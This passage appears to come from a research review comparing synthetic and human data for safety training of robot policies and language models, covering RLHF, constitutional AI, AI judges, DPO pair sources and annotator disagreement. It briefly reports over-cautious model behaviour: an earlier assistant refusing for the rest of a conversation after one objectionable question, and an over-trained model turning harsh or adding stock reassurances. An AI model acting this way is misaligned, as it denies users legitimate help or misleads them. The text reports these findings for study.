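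Later work from the same laboratory went back to using some human data. *InternVLA-A1* (2026) compares data mixtures for pretraining a newer model. Adding human video and real-robot recordings to the simulated data barely changed success in simulation, which was already above 88 per cent. On real robots, the success rate rose from 53.3 to 60.0 per cent for placing a flower and from 33.3 to 53.3 per cent for sorting parts. If each figure comes from the paper's usual 30 trials, successes at sorting rose from 10 to 16, which suggests a benefit but could be chance. In the final mixture, about 72 per cent of the training examples were simulated.

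*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) built simulated scenes automatically from a single video of a real scene. Policies trained on simulated demonstrations in these scenes worked on real robots without further training. When the researchers tested existing policies in both settings, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.911. That figure is for task performance, and Peng and colleagues' simulator predicted task success just as well but predicted violations very poorly.

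### What the comparisons measured

| Comparison | Synthetic source | Same tasks | Same number of demonstrations | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orsini and colleagues | Trained agent | Yes, two | Yes, 11 | Task reward |
| Mandlekar and colleagues, robomimic | Trained agent at several stages | Yes, two | No | Success |
| Zhao and colleagues | Script | Yes, two | Yes, 50 | Success |
| Mandlekar and colleagues, MimicGen | Adapted from 10 human recordings | Yes | Yes, 200 | Success |
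| Tian and colleagues, pretraining | Scripts and planner | No | No | Success |
| Tian and colleagues, single tasks | Scripts and planner | Yes, four | 200 real, 200 to 1,600 simulated | Success |

The success rate reflects some kinds of harm. In Zhao and colleagues' cube task, the gripper has about a centimetre to spare, so a small error can cause a collision that ruins the run. Tian and colleagues class passing a bottle as human–robot interaction, but the success rate for that task does not measure how fast the arm approached or how hard it pulled.

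The planner studies that counted safety violations included no policies trained on human demonstrations. Even in Nguyen and colleagues' driving experiment, which changed only the demonstrator, both demonstrators were programs. There is therefore strong evidence that synthetic data is as good as human data for completing tasks, but little evidence that it is either as good or worse for completing them safely.

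Pretraining results are especially hard to interpret because a policy pretrained on synthetic data can still learn precautions from human demonstrations in the second stage. Synthetic data could therefore be harmless in pretraining but harmful at a later stage.

### A matched experiment

A fair test would use the same tasks, safety monitor, learner and number of demonstrations, and change only whether people or a planner provided the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues' simulator, monitor and teleoperation system would be most of the equipment needed. One teleoperation team mentioned earlier took 48 seconds per demonstration. At that pace, people could match the planner's 8,000 demonstrations in about 107 hours.

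Using the same learner for both sources can make the comparison unfair, because both Orsini and colleagues and robomimic found that the best method depends on the source. In robomimic's hardest two-arm task, a policy with memory succeeded in 71 per cent of trials when trained on human data, and one without memory succeeded in 17 per cent. A researcher who chose the policy without memory would blame the human demonstrations for the learner's weakness. It would be fairer to tune the learner separately for each source, with the same amount of computing, and to fix the length of training in advance, since Kang found that the choice of length can reverse a result.

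The scenes need hazards that people respond to, such as a hand near the robot's path. Operators in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, so they may take less care than they would beside a real person. At least part of the experiment should use a physical robot, with a dummy hand or a full glass next to a laptop.

The researcher should count violations and record the smallest distance to the hand, the speed at that moment and the peak contact force. The researcher should also ask people to judge videos of the runs without telling them which policy they are watching. Testing a third policy, trained on demonstrations from a planner with a speed limit and a wider margin, would show whether a few written rules are enough to remove any difference between the first two.

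The number of test runs depends on how small a difference matters. To distinguish violation rates p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. After training on planner data, Peng and colleagues' best model had an engaged violation rate of 21 per cent. To tell that from 15 per cent takes 7.84 × 0.2934 / 0.0036, or about 640 runs per policy. If the robot touches a task object in only 84 per cent of runs, as it did with the same model, the total rises to about 760.

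Tian and colleagues ran each policy 30 times per task on real robots. With 30 runs per policy, a standard statistical test would miss a fall in violations from 21 per cent to zero more than a third of the time.

The figure of 640 runs also assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same task are correlated. If a shelf is awkward to reach, the robot will tend to hit it every time. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which means about 1,860 runs spread over 93 tasks. Testing both policies on the same tasks offsets some of this increase, because an awkward shelf affects both.

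More test runs cannot make up for too few training runs. Policies trained on identical data differ because training involves chance. In one of Kang's comparisons, which used three training runs per version, the difference in success was uncertain by 21 points either way. If violation rates typically vary by 4 points from one training run to the next, detecting a 6-point difference takes at least seven training runs for each data source.

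## AI-generated preferences in language model safety training

Language model researchers have run something close to the matched experiment that robotics lacks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained the same model once on human preference labels and once on AI preference labels, then had people rate both versions' answers for harm. Raters judged the version trained on AI labels safer. But a preference label contains much less of a person's judgment than a demonstration does, so the result may not apply to robots.

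Developers can use language models instead of people to write example answers, to judge which of two answers is safer, or to do both. For HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, a language model wrote most of the answers and people compared them. In constitutional AI, a later Anthropic method, models both wrote and compared the answers for the safety data.

### From comparisons to a reward model

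Researchers call training on human preference labels reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer first trains a reward model to predict the annotators' choices by giving each reply a score r. The usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A leads by 1 point it is 73 per cent, and if A leads by 3 points it is 95 per cent. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

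average r(reply) − β · D_KL(adjusted model ‖ original model).

The second term limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour, and β sets the strength of that limit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

None of these formulas has a term for the annotator's reasons. If an annotator vaguely senses that a user is in trouble, the reward model can learn this only if enough other labels follow the same pattern.

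### Written principles in place of annotators

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human safety labels with a "constitution" of 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then instructed it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, they trained a model on the rewritten answers.

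In the second stage, the trained model generates two answers to each prompt. An AI judge receives the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these safety comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

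Crowdworkers found models trained on AI-generated safety preferences less harmful than models trained on human safety labels. However, the comparison favoured the AI-generated preferences, because the models trained on human labels were judged by a different standard from the one they had learned. The annotators who supplied those labels were asked only to choose the less harmful answer, and they often chose evasive ones. The crowdworkers who judged the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

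Human labels can also teach crude caution. Anthropic's earlier assistant sometimes refused to engage for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question, because annotators had rewarded refusals. With written principles, the researchers could change the standard by editing a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. But when they trained the model for too long with this method, it became harsh or added stock reassurances, such as telling a user that they were valued after the user asked whether white people were superior.

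Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because they started from the same model and used the same pairs of answers for both kinds of label. People judged 88 per cent of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76 per cent after training on human labels, and 64 per cent before either. The two kinds of label worked about equally well for helpful conversation and summarising. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also found that the order of the answers biased AI judges, especially small ones, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

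A harmless rate does not measure usefulness, so a model that declined every request would score 100 per cent. The result is still direct evidence that replacing human safety labels with AI-generated ones can reduce harmful output.

### Safety data in 2026

Developers now use AI feedback for much more than choosing between two answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they also use AI judges to test models and to score answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria). These scores can serve as rewards in training.

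OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains models to reason about the text of the company's safety rules, without using human-written answers. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company said Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers that fit its values.

Developers still use human labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant method for aligning models with human preferences. Coyne also found that developers' technical reports often explain their labelling choices only partly or not at all, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a model's safety training depends on people.

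### Learning from a model's own answers

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied which model should write the answers. They trained six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training used DPO on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, with the pairs built in different ways. They tested each trained model on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table averages the published results over the six models.

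| Source of the pairs | Average attack success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, best and worst picked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Answers from 11 models, picked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | 26% | 4–41% |
| Answers from 6 models of similar size, picked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred to the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
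| A larger open model's answer preferred to the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset preferred to the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the source of the pairs made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues think mixed pairs teach surface cues. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from a model's own almost perfectly, so the trained model could probably do the same from style alone. The DPO loss on a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the model being trained has come to favour the preferred answer. The pair's influence on further training is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 when m is 0 to 0.007 when m is 5. Once tone or phrasing has pushed m to 5, the pair has almost no further effect, even if the model has learned nothing about harm. In the experiment, the loss on pairs with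 GPT-4o answers fell almost to zero within a few training steps.

The safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. If the two answers are almost indistinguishable, the model may have little difference in safety to learn. The researchers could not identify the cue. For the human-chosen answers, they matched length, removed formatting and matched relevance to the prompt, but attack success barely fell in one case and rose in the other two.

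Some of the effect may come from wrong labels. In the three worst methods, an answer's source decided whether it was labeled as preferred, and nobody checked that the preferred answer was safer. If the model's own answer was already a good refusal, training pushed the model away from refusing. The comparison between a model's own answers and those from the pool of 11 models is fairer, since a reward model picked the answers in both. Training on the model's own answers led to lower attack success in all six cases, though the differences were much smaller.

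Even that result depends on the measure. The researchers also used an older test, which counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. By that test, attacks succeeded on average 54 per cent of the time against models trained on their own answers and 36 per cent against those trained on the pool. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, because a reply can be harmless without a stock refusal, but the ranking relies on an AI judge.

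Wang and colleagues suggest that expensive human data may be unnecessary for safety, but their experiment does not test human-written answers. In the safety dataset they used, people chose between answers that models had written. The result is closer to DAgger, where the expert labels states that the learner has reached. A model's own answers contain the mistakes it actually makes, which may be missing from another model's answers.

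### Judgments that principles leave open

An AI judge with a list of principles still has to decide what to do when they conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use "discretion" for the freedom annotators have in deciding which answer is better or safer. They distinguish three situations:

- **Consensus:** At least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other. In an emergency, for example, giving the number to call is better than telling the user to look for it.
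- **Conflict:** Some principles favour each answer. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" follows the principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** No principle favours either answer.

One study applied 21 principles to two human-labelled safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs of answers.

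When the principles agreed with one another, the human label contradicted them in 28.9 per cent of HH-RLHF cases and 14.4 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted them in 9.3 and 6.9 per cent, respectively. GPT-4o did so in under 1 per cent, but that figure means little because GPT-4o had also determined what the principles favoured.

Buyl and colleagues call annotators' departures from the consensus arbitrary. Many probably are mistakes, but an annotator who noticed a danger that none of the 21 principles covered would also go against the consensus. The measure therefore does not distinguish tacit caution from carelessness. Researchers could separate the two by showing the disputed pairs to experienced annotators who had not seen the first label.

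The researchers also examined which principles took priority when they conflicted. They ranked the principles for each annotator or model, then measured the gap between two rankings as the percentage of pairs of principles that were in opposite order. The gap is zero for identical rankings and averages about 50 per cent for unrelated ones. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a gap of 35 per cent means that about 74 pairs are reversed. The table gives the gap from the human annotators' overall preferences.

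| Compared with human overall preferences | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models the researchers trained on the human labels | 14–21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Human labels for safety alone | – | 32% |

On HH-RLHF, the human labels gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The three commercial models gave more weight to democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. An AI judge's priorities can therefore differ from those of the annotators it replaces.

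But the last row shows that the question judges are asked matters too. When people judged safety alone, their priorities differed more from people's overall preferences than any of the three models' priorities did. Some of the gap between people and AI judges may therefore come from different ideas of what "better" means.

A language model trained with a reward model that matches human priorities may not learn those priorities. Buyl and colleagues used their reward models to train two language models, and neither moved measurably closer to the human ranking. However, they measured this by having the language models choose between answers, and a model's choices may not match what it writes.

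### When safety raters disagree

People also disagree with one another about safety. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety by a large and varied group of people. According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, reports that safety evaluations often have only three to five ratings per item. With so few ratings, the label depends heavily on who the raters are. If 40 per cent of all possible raters would call an answer unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe about 32 per cent of the time.

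It can also depend on which groups the raters come from. In simulations from the same study, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items for bias that other groups marked safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) warns against overinterpreting such differences. It used models to infer the rules that different groups seemed to follow, and some apparently distinctive rules just described, in different terms, cases on which the groups agreed.

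A developer can keep the disagreement in the training data or discard it. Suppose 6 of 10 raters call an answer unsafe, and a classifier gives it a score z, the log-odds that it is unsafe. If the developer keeps all ten ratings, the average loss is

L(z) = −0.6 log σ(z) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(z)).

The loss on the ten ratings is lowest when σ(z) = 0.6, so the fitted log-odds is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer replaces the ten ratings with the single label "unsafe", the loss becomes −log σ(z), which is 0.51 when z is 0.41, 0.05 when z is 3 and 0.007 when z is 5. It keeps falling as z rises, so the label sets no upper limit on z. In practice, developers limit z by ending training early or penalising extreme values, but these limits don't depend on how many raters disagreed.

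Using one human label per answer does not necessarily cause this problem. If 1,000 similar answers each go to a different rater, the raters will label about 600 "unsafe" and 400 "safe", and a classifier that cannot tell the answers apart will still score them near 0.41. An AI judge that gives the same verdict every time would label all 1,000 "unsafe", removing the disagreement from the data. Replacing a varied group of people with one judge can lose information even if the judge always agrees with the majority.

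An AI judge can give a probability instead of a verdict. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the judge's probabilities than with yes-or-no labels. When the judge reasoned step by step, however, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers restricted them to between 40 and 60 per cent. This made the trained model's behaviour less extreme. But the limit applied equally to obvious and disputed cases, so it did not restore information about which answers would divide human raters.

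That information matters when one kind of mistake is worse than another. Suppose 4 of 10 raters call an answer unsafe, and the developer treats this share as a rough probability of harm. If harm is ten times as bad as needlessly withholding the answer, sending it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Withholding the answer is therefore the better choice, even though a majority label would mark it as safe.

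Whether to keep the share of annotators who chose each label depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that if annotators stand in for the developer, disagreement is mostly noise and a majority label is reasonable. If they provide evidence about what a community finds acceptable, the share is what the developer wants to estimate. If they have authority as representatives of the public, majority rule may be a fair way to decide, even though the minority still disagrees.

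Mixing conflicting labels without explanation can also harm training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format, and that stating the preference behind each pair helped avoid this.

### Whether human labels express preferences

All this assumes that human labels are worth preserving. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these labels do not reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

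One annotator in the researchers' data rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed only in wording. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

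The errors did not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the consistent annotators are right, ordinary human labels make models too permissive.

The link between consistency and high ratings may partly come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. The test of wording also used only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

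Low effort is another problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that without monitoring, annotators will drift towards random answers to save effort. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among people who passed attention checks, so closer monitoring would probably not remove them all.

These doubts weaken the case for human labels, but also the usual evidence for AI judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI feedback as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. If human labels are partly arbitrary, a judge that agrees with 80 per cent of them could be copying their errors, and a better judge might agree less often.

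Human judgment can be reliable even when some labels are unstable. An annotator who recognises distress in a message, but can't say how, should recognise it again a week later or after a small change in wording. A developer can have annotators label a sample of items again to find the judgments that are consistent but hard to explain, which are the ones most worth keeping.

### Sending some cases to people

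A developer can have an AI judge label most cases and people label the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to choose which cases go to people. GPT-4o first labels every pair of responses. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the model agrees with each label. They automatically reverse the labels it disagrees with most strongly and send the next group of pairs to human annotators. They then train a new reward model, counting each human label four times, and repeat the process.

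On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6 per cent with human labels for a targeted 6 per cent of the data. The full dataset has about 161,000 pairs, so accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points per thousand human labels. Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced about a sixteenth of that gain. On a set of summaries, targeted selection produced about five times as much gain per label as random selection.

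These gains probably overstate the benefit for safety. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, not from new annotators. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on those labels and reversed the ones that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25 per cent of HH-RLHF. They did this to correct errors, and a model trained on the revised labels performed better according to an AI judge. But reversing the labels also made them easier for a reward model to predict. If an annotator had noticed an unusual danger that the reward model failed to detect, the reversal could have erased the judgment that human review is supposed to provide.

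*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to choose which cases to send to experts. A small amount of expert input helped the models revise their labelling instructions until the instructions worked better than those written entirely by experts. Having experts edit the instructions directly seemed a less effective use of their time. The study concerned large-scale labelling in general, not safety.

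Both methods can miss a case that every model gets wrong with confidence. Developers should therefore also have people review a random sample of cases. If 1 per cent of a judge's confident labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 of those labels has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

Cost need not prevent such checks. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a human preference label at about $0.67 and that of the GPT-4o reference answer used in their scoring method at about $0.005. If an AI label also costs $0.005, having AI label 161,000 pairs and people label 6 per cent of them would cost about $7,300, compared with about $108,000 for having people label every pair.

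### Annotators and robot operators

AI judges and motion planners both replace some human judgment with written rules, but omissions from those rules are likely to matter less for an AI judge. A motion planner follows only its rules and its model of the scene, whereas a language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many precautions that no constitution mentions. To apply a principle about what a wise and friendly person would say, the judge has to use this training to work out what such a person is like, though it may do so badly.

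Human annotators also contribute less than robot operators, who can slow down or stop near a person's hand. Annotators can only choose between existing answers. Suppose a user mentions a terrible week and then asks how many sleeping tablets are safe to take. One answer gives a number and the other is a curt refusal. A careful person might first ask how the user is feeling, but an annotator who would have done so can only pick the refusal, which trains the model to refuse.

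Human annotators, like safety filters, cannot select a precaution that none of the candidate runs contains. Replacing them with an AI judge loses little of the caution that people show when they perform a task themselves, because the annotators' labels contained little of it.

A person who writes the reply, or takes over a conversation when it starts to go wrong, is the closer parallel to a robot operator. If a model writes all the replies instead, the training data may lack the question a careful person would have asked. But a language model can ask that question too, and Bai and colleagues' method of criticising and rewriting answers could produce it if a principle required it.

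A developer could measure the loss by letting annotators reject both of a model's answers and write their own. A second group would then compare those replies with a model's best answers, without knowing which were which. If the human replies more often checked on the user or asked for missing facts before giving risky advice, the developer would know what the model's answers had left out and could add some of it to the written principles.
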